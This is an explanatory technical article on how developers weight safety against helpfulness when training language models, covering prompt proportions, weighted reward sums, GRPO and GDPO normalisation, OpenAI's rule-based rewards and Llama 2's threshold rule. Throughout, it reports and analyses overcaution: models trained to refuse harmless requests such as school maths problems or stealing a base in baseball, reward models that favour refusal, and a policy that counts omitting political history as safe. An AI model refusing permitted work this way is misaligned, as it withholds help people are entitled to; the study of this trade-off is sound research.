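With 10% red-team prompts, the model gains 0.030 and loses 0.045, so training discourages the shift. Raising the share to 20% changes the gain to 0.060 and the loss to 0.040, so training now encourages the shift, even though nobody has changed either reward model or decided that safety should matter more.

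The example assumes that the model can't change its behaviour on one kind of prompt without changing it on the other. If it could tell them apart perfectly, it could refuse every harmful request and answer every ordinary one, and the best model would be the same for any mix containing both. The proportion matters because a model that learns to refuse harmful requests also refuses some ordinary ones. Models that distinguish the two kinds better should therefore be less sensitive to the proportion.

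Refusals spill over most onto borderline prompts, so adding some to the mix changes the sum. Let a fraction β of the prompts be borderline, and suppose the shift towards refusing lowers the score on these by 0.40. It then pays only if

$$0.30\,\rho > 0.05\,(1-\rho-\beta) + 0.40\,\beta$$

When red-team prompts make up 20% of the mix, a shift toward refusal stops giving a net benefit once borderline prompts reach about 6%. It would take many more ordinary prompts to have the same effect, because refusing one carries only an eighth of the penalty for refusing a borderline prompt.

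The scale of the scores also affects the balance between safety and helpfulness. If a tenth of the prompts are red-team prompts, doubling every safety score has the same effect as raising that proportion to 18%. This does not work in GRPO, because dividing the scores by their standard deviation cancels the doubling, so the developer has to change the proportion or weight the prompts in some other way.

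Solved prompts also reduce the weight on safety in practice. If a fifth of the prompts are red-team prompts but the model has solved three-quarters of them, it can still learn about refusing from only 5% of the mix. If all the ordinary prompts remain useful, red-team prompts make up about 6% of the prompts that still have an effect, rather than 20%. A developer who keeps the same mix throughout training therefore gives safety less weight as the model solves more red-team prompts.

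### How much safety data is enough

Meta tested the effect of changing the proportion of safety data while developing Llama 2. It kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and raised the amount of safety data in steps, from none to the full set of about 0.1 million. Safety scores improved, especially for the worst answers, and the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta's own reward models produced both scores, so this result depends on how well they detect unhelpful caution.

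Meta also used a classifier to count refusals. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, the over-refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% as the safety data increased. An average over ordinary prompts would not reveal this rise, because if one in a thousand were borderline, it would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

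Much less safety data can be enough to change a small model. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that mixing a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, into ordinary instruction data made models substantially safer without significantly lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began refusing harmless prompts that looked unsafe. This was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so the formula for J does not apply exactly, but a larger share of refusals still influences the model more.

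The right proportion also depends on model size. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. The larger model was better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones and achieved a better balance between violations and over-refusal. Meta tried different ratios of adversarial, borderline and ordinary examples and chose a separate mix for each size. This fits the argument that the proportion matters less when a model can tell the prompts apart, and Anthropic's 2022 finding that the conflict between helpfulness and safety eases as models grow. A mix tuned on a small model therefore may not suit a large one.

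### Different kinds of harmful prompt need different amounts

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba added varying amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general examples. As the safety data grew, the model's general abilities tended to decline, while its safety did not improve steadily. They suspected that the prompts were teaching different things, and divided them into three types:

- Explicit prompts contain a dangerous fact or term but show no bad intent, such as a question about trying a little-known sedative because it has good reviews.
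- Implicit prompts show bad intent but contain no obviously dangerous words.
- Mixed prompts have both.

The safety score on implicit prompts rose quickly, then levelled off after about 3,000 of them had been added. The score on explicit prompts kept rising up to 100,000. Tan and colleagues think that a model learns to recognise bad intent from a modest number of examples, but has to learn about dangerous substances and terms one at a time. For instance, a model cannot work out from general caution alone that acetaminophen is a common painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin.

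The best mix tested had 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed prompts, together about 5% of the training data. The table gives results for Qwen2-7B. GPT-4 judged safety on 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app, and the helpfulness score is an average over standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Safety examples | Training method | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
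| None (the starting model) | – | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| 20,000 | DPO | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| 60,000 | DPO | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| 14,000 in the chosen mix | DPO | 75.3% | 80.3% |
| 14,000 in the chosen mix | The team's modified DPO | 90.8% | 80.4% |

The paper's main comparison, between the last row and the two larger DPO runs, changes both the data and the training method. The fourth row isolates the effect of the data better, though it comes from a separate set of results that appears to use the same safety test. With plain DPO, the model trained on the chosen mix was almost as safe as the one trained on 60,000 examples and avoided its eight-point loss of helpfulness. Most of the further rise to 90.8% came from the modified training method.

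These safety scores also reflect an unusual content policy, under which Tan and colleagues count some answers as unsafe because they mention politically sensitive events. One of their example prompts asks what happened in Beijing in the 1980s, and the answer labeled safe leaves out a 1989 event that the answer labeled unsafe includes. Part of the increase in safety scores therefore comes from leaving out political events, which many developers would count as over-refusal. The helpfulness tests contain no borderline prompts that would reveal these omissions.

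Even with more data of the right type, no training method raised the score on explicit prompts above 90%. Letting the model look up information and check its own answer raised the score from 73% to 90%. This supports the researchers' view that the model lacked knowledge, which a different prompt mix would not have supplied.

### Balancing prompts to refuse with prompts to answer

In OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues tested the composition of the safety prompts directly. They trained on 2,679 prompts that called for a firm refusal, 2,679 that the model should answer and 513 that called for a gentle refusal, by human count. They then varied one quantity at a time, using a medium-sized model.

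Training on more of the safety prompts made the model safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The style of its refusals improved most. Changing the ratio between prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer produced a clear trade-off, in which safety and over-refusal rose together. The formula predicts this trade-off, since one kind of prompt trains the model to refuse, the other trains it to answer, and their relative numbers set the balance.

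The model, by contrast, handled gentle refusals poorly at first, when there was only about one prompt calling for them for every four prompts to answer. Adding more of these prompts until the two kinds were about equal in number improved the style of the refusals without harming the other safety measures. Too few prompts of one kind can therefore leave the model with too little practice, and adding more need not worsen results elsewhere.

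The data that trains the reward model also needs balancing. Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety comparisons, and it refused every prompt in their test set that it should have answered, even though those comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. This happened because refusals won too many of the comparisons. The team had asked its annotators for varied answers but had not said how many of the harmless prompts should include a bad refusal, and only a third did. As a result, the safety data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

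The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, so the chat model could easily earn reward by refusing. The other 99% of the data could not correct this, probably because it contained no requests for unsafe content and so gave annotators few refusals to reject. The researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt in the safety data with a refusal from a list of about 50. With a reward model trained on the corrected data, the chat model no longer refused everything, but it still refused harmless requests more often than the chat model trained with rule-based rewards.

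A developer can choose a sensible value of ρ for reinforcement learning and still get a model that refuses too much, because the reward model's scores favour refusal. Checking for this before reinforcement learning takes little work. The developer can use the reward model to score a refusal and a good answer to each of a few hundred harmless prompts and see which scores higher.

### Matching harmless prompts to the words that trigger refusal

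Borderline prompts work best when they resemble the specific harmful prompts the model trains on. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusing with the harmless parts too, such as "Can you help me" and the mention of creating a video. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers.

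To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and retrieve documents. As a check, they kept only rewrites that GPT-4o was willing to answer. They also made looser versions that dropped more and more of the original details.

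They then trained a version of Llama 3 with almost all its refusals removed. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the close harmless rewrites. After training only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused all of them and 96% of the loosest rewrites. Their training loss gives a weight of α to refusing harmful prompts and 1 − α to answering harmless ones. Setting α to 0.2 and using ordinary harmless prompts for the other 80% reduced refusals to 71% of the close rewrites and 45% of the loosest. Changing the weight therefore reduced refusals least for the harmless prompts that most resembled harmful ones.

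The team also compared the internal activations of a trained Llama 2 model and found that harmless questions it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than questions it answered. This is a correlation, but it fits the results of the rewriting experiment.

Their remedy is to train the model to answer the harmless rewrites. Each row of the next table combines the same harmful prompts with a different set of harmless ones. Koala is a collection of ordinary user questions, and the hard set consists of borderline prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark.

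| Harmless training data | Refused: Koala | Refused: school maths | Refused: hard borderline prompts | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched rewrites | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Loosest rewrites | 60.3% | – | – | 4.2% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones. The loosest rewrites did no better than the general examples on Koala, which suggests that the close match mattered, not just the source of the prompts. But matching also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 1.4% to 8.0%.

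Even with 22,000 general examples in its training data, the model refused nearly every school maths problem. This is surprising, because Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety data with examples from the same public collection, Alpaca, without a comparable rise in refusals. Xue and colleagues' training settings may explain part of the gap. Xue and colleagues also write that matched data brought refusals below their starting level, but their table for this experiment shows refusals above that level on every test for Llama 3. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently.

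The method also reduced over-refusal when the researchers used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. On harmless prompts that mirror the format of harmful ones, refusals rose from 10% to 67% with general data, but only to 18% with matched data. However, the loss of safety was larger. In one test, the model answered 25% of the harmful requests after training on matched data, compared with 8% after training on general data. A developer using matched prompts would probably need to adjust the proportion again, because each matched prompt reduces refusal more than an ordinary prompt does.

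## Adding the two scores with fixed weights

Once a developer has scored an answer for safety and for helpfulness, reinforcement learning still needs a single number to maximise. The simplest way to get one is a weighted average. If s is the safety score, h the helpfulness score and w a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks before training, the reward is

$$R = w\,s + (1-w)\,h$$

The weight determines how much safety must improve to make up for a loss of helpfulness. At w = 0.5, if helpfulness falls by one point, safety must rise by more than one point for the combined score to increase. At w = 0.8, a rise of more than a quarter of a point is enough.

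### Three answers to one request

Meta published its two reward models' scores for several answers to a user who wanted spicy jokes for a comedy roast. The answers came from versions of Llama 2 trained on different amounts of safety data, but they can stand in for rival answers from a single model.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | R at w = 0.1 | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
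| A: insulting jokes | 0.18 | 0.66 | **0.61** | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| B: a caution, then mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.52 | **0.70** | 0.82 |
| C: a refusal | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.68 | **0.83** |

A scores highest when w is below about 0.20, B from there up to 0.70, and C above that. Moving from B to C gains 0.03 of safety and loses 0.07 of helpfulness, so it raises the combined score only if a point of safety counts for more than 2.3 points of helpfulness.

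A model trained with a KL penalty still gives lower-scoring answers some of the time. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. At w = 0.5, the best model gives B 53% of the time and refuses (C) 43% of the time, because C scores only 0.02 less than B. At w = 0.3, B still scores highest, but refusals fall to 32% and the share of insulting jokes rises from 3% to 19%.

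Equal steps in w may not produce equal steps in behaviour. *SURF* (2026) treats this as a geometric problem and adjusts the weights so that the resulting models are evenly spaced between the two extremes.

The same weight also has to work for every prompt. Meta published scores for another question, about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert. One version of the model described a spicy, sour dish, which was wrong but harmless, and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. Another refused, and scored 0.92 and 0.07. The refusal has the higher total whenever w is above 0.22, so only a weight between 0.20 and 0.22 would avoid both the insulting jokes and the needless refusal. The safety reward model rated a harmless description of food as only slightly more safe than unsafe, an error that no choice of w can correct.

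### Why a stated weight can mislead

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change the pairwise loss used to train it. The constant is also harmless when two scores are added, because it raises the total for every answer to a prompt equally. The spread of the scores matters much more, and nobody sets it directly.

Under the pairwise formula, judges should pick the better answer 95% of the time when the scores differ by 3 points, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5 points. If labellers nearly always agree about which answer is more harmful but often disagree about which is more helpful, the safety scores will spread out and the helpfulness scores will bunch together. The spread then depends on how predictable the judgements were, not on how much the developer cares about each quality.

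Suppose the safety scores for a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 3 and the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding them with equal weights in effect weights safety over helpfulness 6 to 1. If the two scores are uncorrelated, safety accounts for 97% of the variance in the total, so helpfulness barely affects which answers training reinforces.

The problem remains even when both scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, as in Meta's examples. The safety scores of the three roast answers span 0.76, and their helpfulness scores span 0.25. If the developer stretches both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, B becomes the best answer for weights between 0.43 and 0.88, instead of between 0.20 and 0.70, even though the answers haven't changed. With a weight of 0.3, the insulting jokes now score highest instead of the mild ones, so another team can learn little from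 a weight reported without the scale of the scores.

A developer can put the two scores on the same scale by dividing each by its standard deviation before adding them, but the standard deviations change during training. As a model learns to refuse harmful requests, its safety scores bunch together near the top. If the developer measured the standard deviations only at the start, safety will count for less and less in the combined score.

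### What GRPO does to a sum

GRPO doesn't solve this problem, because it recalculates the spread for every group of answers only after adding the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of the totals cancels only changes that scale both scores alike, so any imbalance between them remains. *MO-GRPO* (2025) analyses this bias towards high-variance rewards and corrects it by reweighting each reward according to its variance. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn musical scores into programs, warns of the same bias in sums whose stated weights look balanced.

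Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, normalise each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards. With one safety score and one helpfulness score, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = w_s\,\frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)} + w_h\,\frac{h_i - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{std}(h)}$$

The method then normalises these advantages across the whole training batch, so they don't grow as the developer adds more rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

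Separate normalisation also preserves the difference between passing one test and passing both, which GRPO loses. Suppose each answer gets 1 or 0 for safety and 1 or 0 for helpfulness, and GRPO compares two answers at a time. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes both, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the better answer passes only one test, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the first case and −0.71 and 0.71 in the second, so it reinforces an answer more strongly when it is both safe and helpful.

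However, it does not settle a direct conflict. In a group of two safe but useless refusals and one helpful but unsafe answer, each response has a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to a group like this, but by their own formula the safety and helpfulness terms are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the weights are equal. This is reasonable, since equal weights mean the developer has expressed no preference. Unequal weights break the tie under either method.

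Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool use, mathematics and programming. For tool use, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO lowered accuracy slightly, and the model never learned the format.

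None of these experiments involved safety, where normalising each score separately has its own risk. Suppose a model gives four harmless answers to an ordinary question, with safety scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 and helpfulness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In a plain sum with equal weights, helpfulness varies about 32 times as much as safety, which is what a developer would want here. GDPO gives the two scores equal influence, although the safety differences are probably noise. Most of the rewards Liu and colleagues used were pass-or-fail, and these have no effect when every answer passes. A developer using graded safety scores would need to round them, or ignore the safety term in groups where it hardly varies.

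### When one reward is easier to earn

Normalisation cannot make two goals equally easy to learn. In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for keeping it under 4,000 tokens. A model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can get better at mathematics. Within about 100 training steps, a small DeepSeek model was earning almost all of the length reward under both GRPO and GDPO, and its correctness had dropped. GDPO later recovered the lost correctness better than GRPO did.

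Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for a larger model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard mathematics test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They had better control when they gave the length reward only for correct answers instead of always adding it to the correctness reward.

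Refusal resembles the length reward in this respect. Anthropic's researchers suspected in 2022 that their model became evasive because refusing is easier to learn than helping. If so, a developer who lowers the weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.4 may see no drop in over-refusal and could wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a length limit applies to every answer, while a model can learn to refuse some requests and answer others.

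### Answers that no weight selects

An answer lies on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative is better on one score without being worse on the other. A, B and C are all on it. Meta also published a second refusal of the roast request, with scores of 0.93 and 0.38. C beats it on both scores, so it is off the frontier and would not win at any weight.

A weighted sum can also miss answers on the frontier. An answer D, with jokes somewhat milder than A's, might score 0.60 for safety and 0.50 for helpfulness. It would be safer than A and more helpful than B or C. But D's weighted sum is higher than B's only when w is below 0.06, and higher than A's only when w is above 0.28, so D never comes first.

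On a graph with safety along one axis and helpfulness along the other, D lies below the straight line from A to B. All points with the same weighted sum also lie on a straight line, and changing w only changes its slope. Whatever the slope, A or B has a higher weighted sum than D. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states the general result that a weighted sum cannot reach optimal points where the frontier curves inwards, whatever the weights. A developer who wanted the most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 0.5 would choose D, so setting a minimum safety score and then maximising helpfulness can lead to a different choice from maximising a weighted sum.

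How much this matters depends on whether the developer cares about averages or individual answers. A model that gives B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time averages 0.62 for safety and 0.55 for helpfulness, which beats D on both, so a developer who cares only about averages loses nothing by missing D. But this model insults someone in two conversations out of five, which its average safety score doesn't show. Most content policies set a standard for each answer, so the missing points are a real limitation.

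To trace the frontier, developers usually train several models with different weights, as the Safe RLHF team did with seven. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) did this for answers to red-team prompts, using a variant of DPO, and traced a frontier at least as good as the one from reinforcement learning. *ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that several earlier methods covered only a limited part of the frontier, and attributes this to their use of linear sums. Its method also selects and expands the training data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sum.

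### Rules in place of a safety reward model

Mu and colleagues also add a safety score to a helpfulness score, but they build the safety score from written rules and calculate its weights instead of guessing them. They wanted more exact control than comparisons had given them. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Correcting such a preference in human data may require collecting the data again, whereas a developer can rewrite a rule in minutes.

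The method, called rule-based rewards, works as follows:

1. The developer decides which requests call for a firm refusal, which for a gentle one and which for an answer. The example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.
2. The developer writes propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. OpenAI used 21, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" and "contains disallowed content".
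3. A language model, the grader, reads each prompt and answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
4. The program multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to fall into each of five classes. These run from ideal, through acceptable with flaws in style, to unacceptable, illogical and disallowed.
5. The safety score is a weighted sum of all these probabilities, and the program adds it to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

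In symbols, the total reward for answer c to prompt p is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{help}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where each φ is one of the probabilities. The classes in step 4 matter because a sum of separate propositions would let an answer make up for one fault with several virtues. An ideal firm refusal has to apologise, decline and avoid judging the user all at once, and a product of probabilities is high only if every part is.

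To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each training prompt. For a request that calls for a firm refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two poor ones and an answer containing the disallowed content. The policy determines which is better in each pair, and the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

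averaged over all pairs. This is a hinge loss, and it reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Suppose the helpfulness reward model gives 2.0 to dangerous instructions, 0.8 to a refusal that scolds the user and 0.5 to a short, polite refusal. The polite refusal scores 1.5 points below the dangerous instructions, so that pair has a loss of 2.5. If the rules add −1.0, 1.2 and 2.5 respectively, the totals become 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and the loss for every pair is zero.

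Fitting the weights deals with much of the scale problem, because the procedure adjusts them until the total ranks the answers correctly, whatever scale the helpfulness scores use. There are so few weights that fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per kind of response were enough. The developer can also test the result before reinforcement learning begins, by counting how often a worse answer outscores the ideal one on held-out examples.

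The grader has to be capable. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand to tune the grader's instructions, OpenAI's largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next size down. On requests that the model should answer, a worse answer outscored the ideal one in 1.5% of comparisons with the largest grader and 33% with the smallest. Larger graders also reduced over-refusal in the trained model, while safety stayed about the same.

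### How well the fitted weights worked

OpenAI compared three models of about GPT-4's size. The first trained only on helpfulness data, the second also used human safety comparisons (after the correction for excessive refusal), and the third used rule-based rewards. Research team members judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
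|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab/(a + b), which falls sharply if either is low. The model trained on human comparisons never gave an unsafe answer but refused about 15% of harmless requests. For example, it refused a request for the best way to steal a base in baseball.

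Rule-based rewards beat human comparisons by well over the margin of error. They beat the model with no safety training by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so chance could explain that difference. F1 is also a poor measure of how a model handles harmful requests when most of the test prompts are harmless. Here, 283 prompts called for an answer and 70 for a firm refusal, and the model with no safety training still scored 95.8.

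The models differ more on the 790 unsafe prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. Depending on the moderation tool, 69% to 86% of the helpfulness-only model's answers were safe, compared with 95% to 96% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and about 99% for the one trained with human comparisons. The rule-based model was therefore somewhat less safe on the hardest prompts than the human-comparison model, but it made far fewer needless refusals. All three models scored similarly on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

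Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand. They gave an ideal answer 1 point, one with style flaws 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and a disallowed one −1, then multiplied these values by ten. The next table shows results for a medium-sized model, judged automatically. The paper's appendix seems to swap the headings of the first two columns, so the table follows the main text.

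| Reward | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered | Firm refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score + fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Helpfulness score + hand-set rules | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness score + hand-set rules × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted rules alone on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Human safety comparisons | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
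| Human safety comparisons + fitted rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

In a safety experiment, multiplying the hand-set weights by ten changed the model's behavior even though their proportions stayed the same. The model became safer but over-refused more, and it learned a style of refusal that it had barely learned at the original scale. Fitted weights produced the least over-refusal, while hand-set weights produced the safest model. Fitting reproduces the ranking in the policy, but that ranking does not specify how many needless refusals are as bad as one unsafe answer.

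Leaving out the helpfulness score on safety prompts made only a small difference, which suggests that the rules mostly determined the results on those prompts. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on human safety comparisons had a much larger effect, cutting over-refusal from about 25% to 8% while lowering safety by three points. A developer with an overcautious reward model may therefore be able to correct it without collecting new comparisons.

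The automatic results call for some caution because the propositions used to judge the models also supplied the reward, though the test prompts were new. The human evaluation is a better check, but it covered only the larger models. The method also depends on rules that a grader can verify. Mu and colleagues say such rules would be harder to write for essay quality, which is one reason to keep an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

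### Making safety dominate the sum

Developers can choose weights so unequal that no amount of helpfulness makes up for an unsafe answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, did this for SAFE-PRO, a training method for models that read images as well as text. It teaches a model to ask a question when a request could be either safe or dangerous. For example, a user might send a photo of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and ask for help following the labels. Using one alone is fine, but mixing them releases toxic gas, so the model asks whether the user plans to use one or mix them.

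The reward has four parts:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{safe}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{help}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{over}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

A language-model judge scores whether the final answer is safe (1 or 0) and how helpful the conversation was (0 to 1). R_over is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request, and R_eff is higher when the model asks fewer questions. An unsafe answer can score at most about 0.28, while a safe one scores at least 0.7 even if it is a needless refusal, so the weighted sum always ranks safe answers above unsafe ones.

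These weights also imply how suspicious the model should be before it refuses. Suppose it thinks a request is harmful with probability q, that answering earns the full helpfulness reward and that refusing earns none of it. Ignoring the small reward for efficiency, and writing w_o for the weight on over-refusal, refusing pays when

$$q > \frac{0.2 + w_o}{1 + w_o}$$

With no penalty for over-refusal, the model should refuse once q exceeds 20%. The chosen weight of 0.3 raises that threshold to 38%, and a weight of 1 would raise it to 60%.

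Cai and colleagues report that when they gave safety and over-refusal nearly equal weights in early experiments, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. This may be because needless refusals and unsafe answers were then penalized about equally, so small changes in the mix of prompts between batches could change which behavior earned more reward. The paper gives no figures or training curves for these runs, so they are weak evidence that near-equal weights cause instability in general.

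In the paper's test without the over-refusal penalty, over-refusal on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, rose from 19.7% to 33.5%. The share of dangerous conversations that ended in an unsafe answer also rose slightly, from 15.8% to 18.0%, a difference of about eight of the 391 test conversations. The penalty therefore prevented many needless refusals, with no sign that it made the model less safe. However, SAFE-PRO's model can ask a question instead of guessing, so a model that must either answer or refuse might not do as well.

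SAFE-PRO trains with GRPO on the summed reward, which limits how far the stated weights apply. If all eight answers in a group are safe, the safety term is the same for each and drops out. If they are also equally helpful and none is a needless refusal, only the reward for asking fewer questions is left. Asking one question instead of none lowers the reward by only 0.025 points, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that difference up to a full-sized training signal. The order of priorities therefore holds in groups with both safe and unsafe answers, but in other groups a term the developers meant to be negligible can determine what the model learns.

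## Thresholds and products in place of a sum

A weighted sum of safety and helpfulness scores trades one against the other at the same rate for every request. Some developers have tried to avoid this by using only one of the scores at a time, chosen by the type of prompt or by a threshold, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. Others have multiplied the two scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 in 2025.

### Llama 2's two reward models

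Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama 2* that safety and helpfulness are hard for one reward model to learn together, because it would have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as good answers from bad ones. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each.

Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the chat model, and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. For the safety data, they also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the remaining pairs, annotators preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one 18% of the time, both answers were safe 47% of the time, and both were unsafe 35% of the time.

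Both reward models started from a copy of the chat model, so they had the same knowledge. A reward model that knew less might reward false claims that it couldn't recognise. Meta also added a margin m to the usual pairwise loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the annotator strongly preferred one answer, which pushes the two scores further apart.

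The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model's data was 90% Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's red-team comparisons, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Including the helpfulness comparisons especially improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe, so its score for safe answers probably also reflects how useful they are.

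The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one answer significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one answer significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Accuracy over all pairs looks low because many of the answers were nearly equal in quality, and people also disagree more about those. On safety, the safety model beat the helpfulness model by only 1.7 points. The helpfulness model was trained on a lot of safety data, so it is close to a single mixed model, and the small gap suggests that separate training gained little accuracy on safety. On helpfulness, the safety model was seven points worse than the helpfulness model. The stronger reason for having two models is that Meta could then decide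 which score to use for each answer.

### The rule for choosing a score

Meta tagged the training prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. For an answer with a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

On tagged prompts, only safety counts. On all other prompts, only helpfulness counts, unless the safety score is very low.

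Meta transformed the result in two more steps before using it in PPO. It first took the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), which reverses the function that had squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1. The logit of 0.5 is 0, that of 0.9 is 2.2 and that of 0.99 is 4.6, so differences near the ends of the range become larger. Meta then whitened the scores, shifting and rescaling them to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Touvron and colleagues found that whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

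When answers to a prompt have the same type of score, neither step changes their order. But whitening treats safety and helpfulness scores as one set, so whichever varies more still has more influence on training overall. This is the same problem a weighted sum has, except that it now affects the balance between kinds of prompt instead of the choice between two answers.

### What a threshold of 0.15 catches

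The pairwise loss doesn't fix a score at which an answer becomes safe, so to set a threshold, Meta needed answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. On its safety test set, a threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55.

Recall is the share of unsafe answers that score below the threshold of 0.15. Here it was 55%, so the other 45% scored at or above the threshold. This does little harm on tagged prompts, where the safety score sets the reward anyway. On untagged prompts, however, the rule uses the helpfulness score for these answers. If a model gave 1,000 unsafe answers to untagged prompts and recall stayed the same, training would reward about 450 of them based on helpfulness alone.

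A precision of 0.89 means that 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe and 11% were safe. Precision depends on how common unsafe answers are, and they were very common in Meta's safety data. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs and one was unsafe in 18%, so about 44% of all the answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same proportion, the threshold wrongly caught about 5% of the safe answers.

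If the same error rate held on untagged prompts and only 1% of the answers to them were unsafe, about nine in ten of the answers below the threshold would be safe, and training would discourage them anyway. The real proportion is probably lower, because most answers to ordinary questions look nothing like dangerous ones. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also penalise more safe ones, which may be why Meta accepted a recall of 0.55.

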